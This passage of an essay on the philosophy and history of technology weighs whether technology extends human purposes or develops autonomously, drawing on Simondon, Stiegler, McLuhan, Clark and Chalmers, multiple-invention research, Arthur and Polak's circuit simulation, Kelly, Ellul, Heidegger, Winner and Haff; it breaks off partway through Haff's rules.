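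Simondon dismissed talk of machines having intentions towards humanity, such as that in the *Erewhon* treatise. He wrote that a machine contains human action in a fixed form. Barthelemy (2012), in *Glossary Fifty Key Terms in the Works of Gilbert Simondon*, adds that Simondon objected equally to treating technology as merely a means for human work, because people who think only about use forget how the object functions. On Simondon's account, then, an engineer's purpose prompts each improvement, but which improvements will work depends on the engine.

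### Stiegler on which came first

The French philosopher Bernard Stiegler argued in the first volume of *Technics and Time* (1994) that humans and tools made each other, whereas Kapp's toolmaker has a complete human body before he picks up a stone. Stiegler took from Leroi-Gourhan the point that creatures with small brains already walked upright and made stone tools, so the large human brain developed while tools were already in use. Tools also preserve what their makers learned. A child born among people with flint axes inherits knowledge through the axes that comes from neither genes nor personal experience.

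If this is right, the question of whose purposes came first has no answer for the species as a whole. Nobody wanted to write a letter before there was writing, and the people who invented writing already had aims formed by older tools. Butler's stick-carrying ape raised the same difficulty for the extension view. The autonomy view has a problem too, because it assumes that technology took control of a humanity that had once lived without it, and no such humanity existed.

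In *Postphenomenology and Human Constitutive Technicity*, Pavanini (2024) draws on Stiegler and the German philosopher Peter Sloterdijk to argue that technology has influenced human evolution as well as the way people experience the world. He applies this to the feeling that AI diminishes human beings by reproducing their higher mental abilities. He argues that people have reason to feel this way only if they believe technology played no part in forming those abilities.

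Stiegler's argument is about origins, however, and does not settle whether a particular device serves human purposes. A family has aims before it buys a car, even though older technologies helped form those aims. Family members can later ask whether the car served their aims or replaced them, and whether they are glad of the change.

### McLuhan's servomechanisms and bees

The Canadian media theorist Marshall McLuhan also thought that tools extend the body, as the wheel extends the foot. He added that people have to adjust themselves to their extensions to use them. He called people the *servomechanisms* of their tools, after devices such as thermostats that use feedback to correct their own behaviour. One of his examples was the executive and his clock. The clock extends the executive's sense of time only if he lets it correct him, so he hurries when it shows that he is late and eats at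 one o'clock whether or not he is hungry.

Kapp expected people to recognise themselves in their tools and learn from them. McLuhan thought people usually failed to recognise themselves, and compared them to Narcissus, who mistook his own reflection for another person.

In *Understanding Media*, McLuhan (1964) also restated Butler's clover argument. He wrote that people become, "as it were, the sex organs of the machine world", and help it to evolve new forms as bees help plants. In return, he argued, the machine world fulfils their wishes, chiefly by making them rich. Later in the book he wrote, without the "as it were", that men had always played this part.

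Butler argued in opposing articles that machines extend people and that people help machines reproduce. McLuhan held both views at once, and they are as consistent for the car as for the telephone. Drivers help cars multiply and get an extension of their bodies in return, as bees get nectar for pollinating flowers.

McLuhan's bee comparison is open to the same objection as Butler's, that bees do not design flowers. His one piece of evidence was the "motivation research" of his time, in which investigators looked for buyers' hidden reasons for choosing a product. He said it had revealed a sexual side to people's relation with their cars. If so, some features of cars may have spread because they appealed to buyers and not because they improved transport, much as Simondon said of the missing crank. This comes closer to supporting the reproduction view than anything in *Erewhon*. But a manufacturer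 who studies what attracts buyers and then builds it has foreseen the result, so the process looks more like domestication by manufacturers than pollination.

### Otto's notebook

In *The Extended Mind* (1998), the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers extended the argument from limbs to thinking. They began with the computer game *Tetris*, in which players fit falling shapes into gaps. Turning a shape on the screen takes about 300 milliseconds, including the time to select the button, while imagining the turn takes about 1,000. David Kirsh and Paul Maglio had found that players often turn a shape on the screen to find out whether it will fit, so pressing the button is part of how they solve the problem.

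From such cases, Clark and Chalmers drew a general rule now known as the *parity principle*. When a part of the world works in a way that we would readily call thinking if it happened in the head, it is part of the thinking. They imagined a brain implant that turned the shapes as fast as the computer does. They argued that most people would count the implant's work as thinking, and that the button differs only in being outside the skull.

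Clark and Chalmers's best-known example concerns belief. Inga hears about an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art in New York, remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street, and goes there. Otto has Alzheimer's disease and writes everything he learns in a notebook that he always carries. He looks up the museum, reads "53rd Street" and goes there too. We say that Inga believed the museum was on 53rd Street before she recalled it. Clark and Chalmers argued that Otto also believed it before he opened the notebook, because the entry guides his actions just as her memory guides hers. A man physically identical to Otto, but with "51st Street" written in his notebook, would have walked to the wrong place.

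They did not count every source of information as part of someone's mind. Otto's notebook has four features that make it a clear case:

- It is a constant in his life, and he rarely acts without consulting it when it would be relevant.
- The information is easily available.
- He automatically accepts what he finds there.
- He consciously accepted the information at some time in the past, which is why it is in the notebook.

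Clark and Chalmers were unsure whether the last feature is necessary, since people may acquire beliefs without noticing. They thought the internet would usually lack several of these features.

The main objection is that Clark and Chalmers confuse being connected to a mind with being part of one. Critics call this the coupling-constitution fallacy. Adams and Aizawa, in *Defending the Bounds of Cognition*, illustrate it with a joke about a pencil that thought 2 + 2 = 4 because it "was coupled to the mathematician". According to Piredda (2017), in *The Mark of the Cognitive and the Coupling-Constitution Fallacy*, the other main criticism is that the theory lacks a "mark of the cognitive", a criterion for what makes a process thinking. Adams and Aizawa accept that minds could in principle extend beyond the body, but deny that they do.

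Clark replied in *Coupling, Constitution and the Cognitive Kind* with a matching joke about a single neuron in a monkey's brain. A neuron can't think by itself, yet it is part of a system that thinks, so a pencil's inability to think doesn't rule it out as part of such a system. This answers the original joke but doesn't meet the demand for a criterion. The parity principle can't provide one, because someone who is certain that a notebook is not memory can apply it in reverse and conclude that a notebook sewn into Otto's head would not be memory either.

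Whoever writes in Otto's notebook can influence where he walks, whether the notebook is part of his mind or only something he relies on. Clark and Chalmers asked whether Otto would believe an entry someone else had slipped in, and left the question open.

### Generative AI as an extension

Clark returned to the theory in *ChatGPT, extended* (Smart, Clowes and Clark, 2025). He and his colleagues gave a language model, a program that generates text, an external memory by dividing 58 of his publications into short passages and storing them in a database. When a user asks a question, an app finds the passages closest to it in meaning and adds them to the model's input, with an instruction to answer as Clark. They called the result Digital Andy and concluded that, unlike Otto with his notebook, it was not an extended system. Digital Andy could not answer as it does without the database, so dependence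 on an outside store is not enough to make a system extended. The app searches the database and passes the results to the model, whereas Otto decides for himself when to open his notebook.

More often, a person relies on the model. New Scientist quotes Clark as saying "offloading begets offloading", meaning that people who hand over one mental task may go on to hand over more. He considers this neither good nor bad in itself, but worries about what happens to people who depend on generative AI if it becomes unavailable.

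Someone who asks a chatbot before most decisions, gets an answer at once and accepts it seems to meet the first three of Clark and Chalmers's conditions. The fourth is harder to meet because a chatbot composes a new answer that its user has never considered, while Otto's notebook contains what Otto put there. *Generative midtended cognition* (2024) describes this difference as more than a matter of degree, and argues that generative AI takes part in forming an intention as well as carrying it out. For example, a writer may accept a suggested ending to her sentence and then build the next paragraph on a point she had not meant to make. The paper lists loss of creative ability among the possible harms.

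Other writers also describe technology as an extension of people, but add a warning or a rule. In an online discussion of Go players who rely on AI, Vazquez Nunez praises the extension of minds but says it carries a "perpetual risk of self-disempowerment". Noller argues that language models are part of extended human agency and that people should govern them as such, rather than as independent moral subjects.

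### Extensions that change their users' aims

Calling something an extension of a person describes how closely it is connected to their abilities, but doesn't imply that the person's aims stay the same or that the tool serves those aims. Clark and Chalmers, for example, suggest that a waiter who remembers a customer's favourite meals might hold some of the customer's beliefs, and perhaps even some of his desires.

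Suppose the restaurant tells the waiter to recommend its most profitable dishes. The customer trusts him, orders what he suggests and after a year prefers those dishes. The waiter is as reliable and as easy to consult as before, so he is still an extension of the customer by the first three conditions. Each meal gives the customer what he asked for, but the restaurant chose how his tastes changed without his knowledge.

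This isn't necessarily bad for the diner. He may like the new dishes more than the old ones, and people often acquire good tastes from someone who profits by teaching them. But asking only what he wants now can't show whether the waiter served him, because the waiter helped produce those wants. It would be better to compare them with what he wanted at the start, see whether he still approves of the change once he learns how it came about, and check whether he can still get his old favourites if he asks for them.

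## Inventions that grow out of earlier inventions, 1917 to 2010

Simondon held that the workings of an engine limit which improvements an inventor can make. Forty years earlier, American social scientists had begun to argue that it hardly matters who the inventor is. If they were right, that would strongly support the autonomy view.

### Interchangeable inventors

In *The Superorganic* (1917), the anthropologist Alfred Kroeber argued that heredity does not explain why civilisations differ. He was arguing partly against the eugenics movement, which hoped to improve society by breeding better people. Kroeber accepted that some people are born more able than others. But he thought that an inventor's civilisation supplies the content of the invention, so a hundred Aristotles in caves would have done less for science than a dozen plodders in the twentieth century.

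Kroeber's main example was the theory of natural selection, which Charles Darwin and Alfred Russel Wallace reached independently. He argued that if Darwin had lived fifty years later, Wallace would have reached it first. If Darwin had lived fifty years earlier, he would not have thought of the idea, or he would have dismissed it, or the world would have ignored it. If both men had died before publishing, others close behind them would have developed the theory.

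Gregor Mendel's laws of heredity fit this argument less well. Mendel published them in 1865, and biologists took almost no notice. In 1900 three researchers independently arrived at the same laws within a few weeks. Kroeber dated the discovery to 1900 and concluded that nobody could have made it at any other time, although Mendel already had. He could say this only by dating a discovery from when other scientists take it up, and by that rule no discovery can come before scientists are ready for it. The case is good evidence that scientists have to be ready for an idea before they will use it, but not that nobody can have the idea sooner.

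Kroeber added a list of *multiple inventions*, cases in which two or more people independently made the same invention at about the same time. It includes the telephone, the steamboat, photography and anaesthetics. He chose the cases as illustrations and did not count the inventions that had only one inventor. He also included the South Pole, which Roald Amundsen and Robert Scott reached five weeks apart. They were racing each other to a place that everyone knew existed, so their arrivals are not evidence that two people will have the same idea.

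The sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas made a longer list for *Are Inventions Inevitable?* (1922). According to Kelly (2010), they searched scientists' biographies, letters and notebooks for parallel discoveries and inventions made between 1420 and 1901. They found 148, and concluded that an invention becomes inevitable once its preconditions exist, no matter who is alive to make it. They asked, "Given the railroad and electric motors, is not the electric railroad inevitable?"

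Another American anthropologist, Leslie White, drew a broader conclusion in a 1948 essay, calling human control over civilisation an "anthropocentric illusion". He thought culture develops according to its own laws and people's decisions are products of it. The fact that inventors are interchangeable does not establish this. If two chemists independently find the same pesticide, stopping one of them would not have prevented its discovery, but a parliament can still ban the pesticide. White could answer that the ban would also be a product of the culture. But by that standard nobody controls anything, and we learn nothing in particular about technology.

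### What counts as the same invention

Ogburn and Thomas listed five claimants to the invention of the steamboat, among them the Marquis de Jouffroy and Robert Fulton. Jouffroy ran a steamboat in France in 1783. Fulton began his passenger service on the Hudson River 24 years later, in 1807, and by then he could have learned from earlier boats.

The count also depends on how broadly someone describes the invention. All five men put a steam engine in a boat, but their boats differed. The electric lamp raises the same problem. The Psychologist uses it to illustrate the view that an invention can be "in the air", so that the lamp would have appeared even if Thomas Edison or Joseph Swan had never lived. Swan's early lamps had a thick carbon rod with low electrical resistance, whereas Edison used a thin filament with high resistance, which let him supply many lamps through affordable copper wires.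 Fewer people invented a lamp suited to lighting a city than invented an electric lamp. In Leroi-Gourhan's terms, the broad description picks out a tendency and the narrow one picks out a fact.

The telephone is a stronger case. (Roughly) Daily (2025) quotes an essay by Brian Potter on the patent that Alexander Graham Bell filed on 14 February 1876, a few hours ahead of his rival Elisha Gray. The companies that owned the two inventions spent millions of dollars on the dispute before settling it in 1879. They probably would not have done so if the devices had been obviously different.

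The lists also mix inventions with discoveries. Two astronomers predicted Neptune's position in 1846, and they agreed partly because the planet was already there. An engineer designing a boat isn't looking for something that already exists, although physics limits which designs will float.

Researchers now have more systematic ways to find duplicates. Michaël Bikard's method looks for pairs of scientific papers that later authors repeatedly cite together inside the same brackets. It found 10,927 pairs in a database of 29.3 million papers, though Bikard told INSEAD Knowledge that some of these "paper twins" are more alike than others.

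### Merton's reversal

In a 1961 paper quoted in *Classics in Historiography of Science*, the sociologist Robert Merton argued that all scientific discoveries are "in principle multiples". On this view, when only one person makes a discovery, other people would usually have made it too if they had not heard about it first. Merton thought that earlier writers had tried to explain the wrong thing, and that discoveries made only once need a special explanation.

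Part of Merton's evidence was the behaviour of scientists. As Brooke explains in the *London Review of Books*, Merton thought that their anxiety about priority shows that they expect rivals to overtake them. He also cited Henry Cavendish, who left many of his discoveries unpublished. Other scientists later made them again without knowing of his work.

Cavendish's notebooks are better evidence than a list of disputes, because nobody could have copied from them. But Merton's general claim is hard to test, because a discovery made by two people supports it, and a discovery made by one person is counted as something others would have found if that person hadn't found it first. Scientists can also fear being beaten even when they have no close competitor.

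Merton was more cautious two years later in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science* (1963), where he wrote that discoveries are inevitable only under conditions that nobody has properly identified. Historians know who solved a problem, but usually not how many others tried and failed. Merton warned that if funders pay only one or two groups to work on a difficult problem, to avoid wasteful duplication, its solution "may become anything but inevitable". He also thought that other scientists would eventually make all of a scientific genius's discoveries, but that it would take a large number of less talented people to do so.

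### The inventions that nobody makes

The historian of science Derek de Solla Price offered another explanation for multiples in *Little Science, Big Science* (1963). He imagined 1,000 blindfolded people, each reaching up at random for one of 1,000 apples on a tree. Several people will sometimes grab the same apple, even though no apple was bound to be picked.

Any one picker has 999 chances in 1,000 of missing a particular apple. The chance that all 1,000 pickers miss it is 0.999 multiplied by itself 1,000 times, or about 0.37. So more than a third of the apples stay on the tree. The general formula is the Poisson distribution, which applies when many people each have a small, independent chance of making the same thing. If a possible invention has *μ* independent makers on average, the probability that it has exactly *k* is

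*e*⁻*ᵘ* × *μᵏ* / *k*!

where *u* in the exponent stands for *μ*, *e* is about 2.718 and *k*! means 1 × 2 × … × *k*. With an average of one maker, nobody makes 37% of possible inventions, one person makes 37%, two people make 18% and three people make 6%.

For the 1961 paper, Merton and his colleague Elinor Barber had examined 264 multiples. In Price's model, 1,000 possible inventions would also produce about 264:

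| Number of independent makers | Price's model, per 1,000 possible inventions | Merton's 264 multiples |
|---|---|---|
| None | 368 | Unknown |
| One | 368 | Not counted |
| Two | 184 | 179 |
| Three | 61 | 51 |
| Four | 15 | 17 |
| Five or more | 4 | 17 |

The model fits well for two, three and four makers but predicts too few cases with five or more. One likely reason is that the average number of independent makers differs between inventions. The chance that nobody makes an invention is under 1% if it would attract five makers on average, and 90% if the average is a tenth of a maker. Historians may also be more likely to record a discovery when many people claim it.

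Multiples can therefore be common even though many inventions never get made. In the model, 42% of the inventions that somebody makes have more than one maker. A historian who studied only those inventions would find many multiples and might conclude that invention is inevitable, because the 368 possible inventions that nobody made would not appear in any archive.

Price's model is compatible with the part of Kroeber's argument about what people are able to invent, since nobody without electricity could invent the electric lamp. The psychologist Simonton, who developed the chance explanation further, tried to combine the two. He treated the chance combination of ideas as the primary cause of scientific creativity, with logic, genius and the spirit of the times helping or constraining that process.

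The main weakness of the comparison with Merton's counts is that they come from a collection of multiples and not from a sample of all discoveries. In *How common is independent discovery?*, the economist Matt Clancy points out that such lists show only that multiples are possible. He reviews attempts to measure how often they occur:

- A survey of 1,947 academics in 1966 found that 63% had lost a discovery to someone else at least once, but only 1.2% said it had already happened to their current project. If they were halfway through on average, the risk for each project was about 2.5%.
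- In structural biology, where researchers deposit almost every protein model in a shared database, 2.9% of proteins from 1999 to 2017 had more than one independent discoverer.
- The US patent office decided 1,329 disputes over who was first to invent between 1998 and 2014, which is about 0.02% of the successful applications from the relevant years.

If 2.5% of actual discoveries are made independently more than once, the Poisson formula implies that each possible discovery is made an average of about 0.05 times, so about 95% of possible discoveries remain unmade over the period in question. This calculation assumes that every discovery is equally likely, which is certainly false, but it gives some idea of how much depends on the rate of multiple discovery.

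Someone else may later publish an idea that a scientist drops. Clancy estimates that if the chance of this is 2% to 3% each year, there is a 54% to 67% chance that nobody will publish the idea within 20 years. He thinks independent discovery is relatively common for ideas that people already expect to be important. Ogburn and Thomas drew mainly on famous cases, so their argument may be roughly right for the telephone but wrong for most inventions.

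Scientific communities that were cut off from each other provide a different kind of test. Clancy describes research which found that the titles of scientific papers from the two sides in the First World War grew less alike in each year of the war, when scientists had trouble getting the other side's journals. During the Cold War, Soviet mathematicians developed whole fields that Americans had barely touched. After the Iron Curtain fell, the American mathematician Persi Diaconis found a Soviet colleague who could help with a problem he had been unable to solve for 20 years. Kroeber would have expected the Americans to develop more of this mathematics on their own.

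### Technology built from technology

Kroeber said that civilisation supplies the content of inventions but did not explain in detail how. The economist W. Brian Arthur's explanation is that people build every new technology from existing ones, as Ogburn had also observed in 1922. For example, in 1912 engineers combined the triode, a type of vacuum tube, with other parts to make an amplifier. The amplifier made it possible to build an oscillator, which generates steady electrical waves. Amplifiers and oscillators, together with other components, led to radio transmitters and receivers, and then to broadcasting.

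If this is right, each new device also increases the number of devices that people could build next. Ten components make 45 pairs, and 20 make 190. Most of the pairs will be useless, but the number of pairs grows much faster than the number of components.

Arthur and the computer scientist Wolfgang Polak turned the idea into a simulation, which they described in *The Evolution of Technology within a Simple Computer Model* (2004) and published in a journal in 2006. Their technologies were logic circuits, which turn true-or-false inputs into true-or-false outputs. In most runs the computer started with a single part, a NAND gate, whose output is false only when both of its inputs are true. They also gave the computer a list of needs, which were useful functions such as AND and OR, comparing two numbers, and adding numbers of up to eight binary digits, or bits.

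At each step the computer wired together up to 12 existing circuits at random and compared the result with the list of needs. It kept a new circuit that came closer to meeting a need than any existing one, or that did the same job with fewer parts. The new circuit then replaced the inferior one everywhere and became a component for later circuits.

Within 250,000 steps the computer had produced a circuit for adding 4-bit numbers and another for testing whether two 4-bit numbers were equal. When Arthur and Polak cut the list of needs to those they thought useful for building adders, the computer produced an 8-bit adder within 64,000 steps. With the longer list, some runs took more than 675,000 steps to produce even a 4-bit adder. There are more than 10 to the power of 177,554 possible functions with as many inputs and outputs as an 8-bit adder, so the computer had practically no chance of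 finding the right one by picking a function at random.

The computer succeeded because it could use its solutions to easier problems. A full adder adds two bits and a third carried over from the previous column. When Arthur and Polak removed the full adder from the shorter list of needs, the computer did not find even a 2-bit adder in a million steps. It also did worse when they replaced the intermediate needs with random functions of the same size. The method depended on needs that built on one another, so that repeating a simple pattern would meet a harder need.

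New circuits also made old ones obsolete. When a better design left a component with no remaining use, the computer dropped it, along with any of its parts that nothing else used. The sizes of these waves of removals roughly followed a power law, with many small waves and a few large ones. Arthur and Polak compared them to the economist Joseph Schumpeter's "gales of destruction", as when the end of horse transport put blacksmiths and carriage makers out of business. They also saw a sign of "self-organized criticality", a state in which a system produces disturbances of every size without anyone adjusting it. They acknowledged that this evidence is only suggestive, because their networks were too small to produce very large waves.

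One 4-bit adder contained a spare 3-bit adder that did nothing. The spare adder resembles the useless knob on the pipe in *Erewhon*, except that smaller circuits without the spare parts usually replaced such designs. In a market, a useless part would survive longer if it cost almost nothing or if buyers liked it.

In *An Experiment in Evolution*, an extract from his book *The Nature of Technology*, Arthur also reports that runs with the same starting part and the same needs produced different results. Only the simpler circuits were close to inevitable. They appeared in every run, but in a different order, so later circuits often had different components. Some complex needs went unmet, and which ones varied from run to run.

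### Where the needs come from

The computer wired circuits together at random, so the search got its direction from the list of needs, which Arthur and Polak wrote. They would have preferred simulated agents to generate the needs, but decided against the extra complication. Arthur asks readers to imagine "little logicians and accountants" with a long wish list that never changes.

In an economy, the list stands for whatever leads people to keep one device and drop another. This seems to favour the extension view, because a technology survives only by meeting a need or by being part of something that does. But existing technologies create some of the needs, as Arthur and Polak recognise. A car needs fuel, a road and someone to repair it. If most needs were like these, people could meet all their needs and still spend most of their effort keeping machines running. The simulation can't show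 what share of needs technologies create, because its circuits never add anything to the list.

People can arrive at a complex technology that none of them planned. The makers of a component don't have to foresee its later uses, but they need some reason of their own to want it. Arthur suggests that radar might not have developed without radio and the need for radio communication. The engineers who built amplifiers for radio had their own aims, which did not include detecting aircraft.

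The same result weakens the claim that inventions are inevitable. After one need was removed from the list, the adders that depended on it did not appear for at least a million steps. People who decide which components are worth paying for may therefore influence inventions that nobody has yet imagined. A single government might have little such influence if other countries want the component anyway.

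In a note, Arthur and Polak say that technology "creates itself" if we leave aside the human activities that create new technologies. Leaving them aside is reasonable for studying how devices depend on earlier ones, but it omits the buyers, engineers and governments whose purposes are in dispute.

### Kelly's technium

Kelly argued that the technium, his name for technology as a worldwide system, develops in a direction of its own. As evidence, he cited multiples, which are inventions or discoveries that different people make independently. His examples in *Progression of the Inevitable* include logarithms, which three mathematicians invented, and the typewriter, which several inventors in England and America produced at the same time. He also cites three discoveries in chemistry, each made by different people within about a month. Kelly calls this convergence, the word biologists use when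 unrelated species evolve similar features, such as the fins of sharks and dolphins.

But Bell and Gray, unlike sharks and dolphins, could have learned from each other, since they worked in the same country with much the same science and telegraph equipment. Peoples who had no contact provide better evidence. Farmers in Mexico and the Near East independently bred cereals from wild grasses, so this step may be likely wherever people settle among suitable plants. Yet the wheel led to carts in the Near East, while the wheeled figures of ancient Mexico apparently never did. Arthur found much the same pattern of early convergence followed by divergence in his repeated runs. Case studies of design choice show better than lists of multiples how different later technologies could have been.

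In The Technium's *Humans Are the Sex Organs of Technology*, Kelly goes further and argues that the technium has an agenda, even though it would die without people. Human minds depend on animal bodies, he points out, yet people have aims that other animals lack. He also compares technology to a two-year-old, who depends on its parents but still makes demands. He describes humans as technology's parents and, for now, its reproductive organs, "the mysterious walking-around glands" that make more machines. He admits that no technology yet reproduces by itself, but expects this to change because computers already help design chips and robots help make robots.

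His main evidence that technology has an agenda is a feedback loop. Technology makes people richer and gives them more leisure to consume, which leads to more technology, and keeping that going takes still more technology. He says a system with an agenda would develop exactly this strategy to preserve itself.

Such a loop can also exist without an agenda. When snow melts, the darker ground underneath absorbs more sunlight and warms the air, which melts more snow, but the warming has no goal. If technology multiplies because each device adds to the possible combinations and people profit from some of them, its growth needs no further explanation. The comparison with a child doesn't help either. When parents move the biscuits to a higher shelf and a two-year-old fetches a chair, they have good evidence that the child wants the biscuits. When a technology spreads despite a government ban, it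 does so through the efforts of smugglers, customers and rival governments.

Kelly can reply that by "wants" he only ever meant tendencies. The objection then doesn't count against the trend he describes, which may well be hard to stop. He is also right that technology could have an agenda even though it depends on people, but this only answers an objection and isn't evidence that the agenda exists.

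His prediction that machines will one day make machines unaided could come true without giving the technium aims of its own. Arthur says his experiment ran with no human intervention once he and Polak had pressed the return key. The computer did all the combining, testing and replacing, but Arthur and Polak had written the list of needs it worked through.

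## Technology as a system with its own ends, 1954 to 2020

Arthur and Polak had to give their computer a list of needs before it could develop any circuits. Half a century earlier, in *The Technological Society* (1954), the French sociologist and Protestant theologian Jacques Ellul had argued that people in modern societies no longer begin by deciding what they need. He thought that they adopt the most efficient method and adjust their aims to it.

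### How technique becomes autonomous

Ellul defined *technique* as "the totality of methods rationally arrived at and having absolute efficiency" in every field of human activity. The term covers machines such as the power loom, but also bookkeeping, propaganda and the selection of jet pilots.

Ellul thought the single-minded pursuit of efficiency was new. Swiss soldiers of the sixteenth century carried at least nine forms of great sword, and he attributed the variety to the smiths' habits and tastes. In the nineteenth century, makers of sewing machines still decorated them with cast-iron flowers, but soon gave this up as wasteful.

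Jacques Ellul's account of the textile industry contains his whole argument, which starts with what he calls *automatism*. Once engineers have measured two methods, he writes, nobody chooses between them, just as nobody chooses whether 4 is greater than 3. A mill owner who compares two looms finds out which is more efficient and buys it.

The next step is *self-augmentation*, in which each technical advance leads to others. Weavers with the flying shuttle of 1733 used yarn faster than spinners could make it, and James Hargreaves's spinning jenny removed the shortage. Spinners then made more yarn than weavers could use, so Edmund Cartwright built a power loom. Ellul also gives the more recent example of waste-disposal units in kitchen sinks, which made housework easier but polluted the rivers, so engineers had to find a way to put oxygen back into the water. He concludes that technical progress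 within a civilisation is irreversible, and that it speeds up because more techniques allow more combinations.

Ellul then describes how different kinds of technique become linked. Mill owners grouped their looms around one engine and had to organise the work. Selling the extra cloth required banks, insurance and better transport. Workers and customers crowded into cities, which needed planners, as well as mass entertainment to make life bearable. Only a strong state could coordinate all this, and it needed propaganda and schools because force alone did not make people cooperate.

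Ellul argued that by this stage nobody can keep the cheap cloth without the rest of the system, because changing one part means changing them all. He called technique *autonomous* because he thought its own requirements now determined its course, while economics, politics and morality adapted to it.

### Efficient at what?

The comparison with 3 and 4 works only if people have agreed what to measure. One loom may weave more cloth per hour, another may weave more per pound spent, and a third may spoil less yarn. Ellul mentions managers who gave up high production for steadier production, and says they had found the old method less efficient "from another point of view". But someone had to choose that point of view, which is the kind of choice he says people no longer make.

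He also reports that companies bought patents to keep new machines out of use, and bought working machines to destroy them, as happened with England's largest glass factory in 1933. He takes this as a sign that capitalism was holding technique back and would not survive the conflict. These purchases are better evidence that owners still put profit before technical efficiency.

The links between techniques are also looser than Ellul claims. He says the new industries needed better transport, but also that it came fifty years too late. Merchants dealt with surplus yarn partly by hiring more hand weavers, whose numbers in Britain kept growing until the 1820s, long after Cartwright patented his power loom in 1785. If people can put up with a bottleneck for decades, the need for an invention does not explain when it spreads.

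Ellul sometimes calls a technology necessary when doing without it is possible but more expensive. French planners who wanted large oil tankers to unload at Lavera, near Marseille, had to build the port to international standards. Ellul says it was impossible to go on without such a port, but he also says that doing without one added about three dollars to the cost of each ton, which France had been paying.

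Ellul thought the Soviet Union had in effect tested Marx's explanation, because its factories had no capitalist owners. He saw much the same methods on both sides of the Cold War, and expected France to resemble the United States in thirty years and China perhaps in eighty. This similarity counts against blaming capital alone. But the two blocs were arming against each other, so each had a reason to copy whatever worked for the other, and a country without such a rival might have chosen differently.

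In the foreword to the American edition, Ellul called his forecast a probability, not fate, and said that a general war or a growing awareness of the danger might prevent it. He sounded less open to other outcomes in the chapter on technique, where he wrote that it was useless to hope for any modification of the system.

He was also inconsistent about ends. He wrote that the evolution of techniques "loses all finality", meaning that it has causes but no goal, and later in the same chapter that people must accept "the specificity and autonomy of its ends". The two statements are compatible if the ends belong to particular methods. A railway timetable serves punctuality even if some passengers would rather the train waited for them, but that does not mean timetables, looms and police forces share a further goal.

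Heystee (2023), in *Jacques Ellul, AI, and the Autonomy of Technique*, says that Ellul did not literally mean that technique exists apart from the people and machines that carry it out. Heystee still calls technological society out of control, because people have organised it for efficiency instead of human ends, and argues that writers who fear a future out-of-control AI, such as the philosopher Nick Bostrom, have overlooked this. But the two fears are different. Bostrom's imagined machine pursues an objective, whereas efficiency can't be anyone's only objective, because people have to be efficient at something.

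### Heidegger on technology as a way of seeing

In *The Question Concerning Technology* (1954), the German philosopher Martin Heidegger asks what technology is before asking who controls it. The usual answer is that technology is a human activity and a means to human ends. Heidegger accepts this as correct, even for a jet aircraft or a radar station. But he thinks a correct statement can miss what is essential about a thing, and that this one encourages people to believe they only have to master technology.

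Heidegger's argument depends on the idea of a cause. A means brings something about, so he asks what bringing about is, using a silver chalice as his example. Following Aristotle, he names four things responsible for the chalice: the silver, the form of a chalice, the religious rite it is for, and the silversmith. On his reading of the Greeks, the smith considers the other three and lets the chalice appear, rather than simply producing an effect. Heidegger concludes that making is a way of *revealing*, which roughly means letting something show itself as a certain kind of thing.

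Heidegger argues that modern technology also reveals things, but by demanding something from them. A windmill turns when the wind blows and stores nothing, whereas miners stockpile coal so that its heat is available on demand. An old wooden bridge joined the banks of the Rhine, but a hydroelectric plant makes the river a supplier of water power. He says that even the scenic Rhine is now on call for the holiday industry.

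Heidegger calls things that are there to be used on demand *standing-reserve*. He calls the way of revealing that presents them like this *Enframing*, and writes that it is "nothing on the order of a machine" (translated in *The Question Concerning Technology and Other Essays*).

Heidegger says people appear as stock too. His example is a forester who walks the same paths as his grandfather but now takes orders from the timber industry, which supplies cellulose for the paper on which newspapers print ready-made opinions. Yet he says people never become mere stock, because they also do the ordering. In a related lecture, *The Turning* (1962), he says technology only seems to be a means in human hands, while people are "ordered forth to lend a hand" to it.

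The usual definition of technology is insufficient because it takes people's ends for granted. Someone has to see a river as a source of power before wanting to build a power station on it. According to 1000-Word Philosophy's *Martin Heidegger on Technology* (2025), Heidegger worried less about nuclear war or automation than about people becoming unable to see the world in any other way.

This way of seeing is probably not modern. Heidegger uses Aristotle's four causes to recover an older understanding, but Aristotle also called a slave a living tool. Millers stored energy behind dams for centuries before anyone built a power station. Heidegger could reply that people once saw only some things this way and now see everything this way. But that is a claim about how most people see most things, and his examples are not enough to establish it. People who depend on a river for electricity can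 also enjoy fishing in it, and may object to a proposal for another dam.

### Winner on ends that follow means

The American political theorist Langdon Winner developed a version of the autonomy view that is easier to check in *Autonomous Technology* (1977). It centres on *reverse adaptation*, which Mars Hill Audio describes as people adjusting their ends to match the character of the available technical means. The same page quotes Merton's similar remark that "know-how" acquires an ultimate value in a technological society.

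Ellul takes the example of bread from the historian Sigfried Giedion. Dough did not suit the first mechanised bakeries, so manufacturers tried to change the bread, and mechanisation succeeded because people's taste changed too. Customers could at first judge the machines by the kind of bread they already wanted, but later they wanted the bread the machines could make, and by that standard the machines worked well.

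Winner was more interested in large organisations. He argued that they can influence their markets and regulators, look for a mission that suits the equipment they already have, promote the needs they serve, and find or create a crisis that justifies their expansion. Suppose a government agency builds a rocket to reach the Moon. Afterwards it still has engineers, launch pads and suppliers in many politicians' districts, so it proposes going to Mars to keep them in use.

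This account doesn't require machines to have a will. It relies on engineers wanting to keep their jobs and politicians wanting to keep their seats. The Frailest Thing's *Reframing Technocracy* quotes Winner as asking "What governs?" instead of "Who governs?". He wanted to know whether certain conditions and requirements determine how an advanced society operates, whoever holds power. For example, a socialist and a conservative transport minister both have to find money to repair the same motorways.

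Ibo van de Poel, in *Three philosophical perspectives on the relation between technology and society* (2020), attributes to Winner the view that technology appears autonomous because people misconceive it. Winner did think people too readily forgot their own part in technology, and he read *Frankenstein* as the story of an inventor who abandons his creation and refuses responsibility for it. But reverse adaptation is more than a misconception, because the space agency's staff may understand exactly why they now want to go to Mars and still need the work.

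Reverse adaptation is not necessarily bad for people, just as the waiter's influence was not bad for his customer. People who like the new bread and can still buy the old kind have lost much less than those who have no alternative.

### Haff's six rules

The American geologist Peter Haff (2014), in *Humans and technology in the Anthropocene*, applied the autonomy view to the whole planet. His *technosphere* consists of everything that people have built on the Earth's surface, together with the people and institutions that manage it, as Oregon State University's *Differentiating the Concepts of Biosphere, Technosphere, and Technobiosphere* explains. Haff says that no equations are available for predicting its course. He compares the situation with nineteenth-century biology, when Darwin had no equation for the future of life but could state principles. Haff states six rules:

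- **Inaccessibility:** large components of the technosphere cannot directly influence the behaviour of their human parts.
- **Impotence:** most people cannot significantly influence the behaviour of large technological systems.
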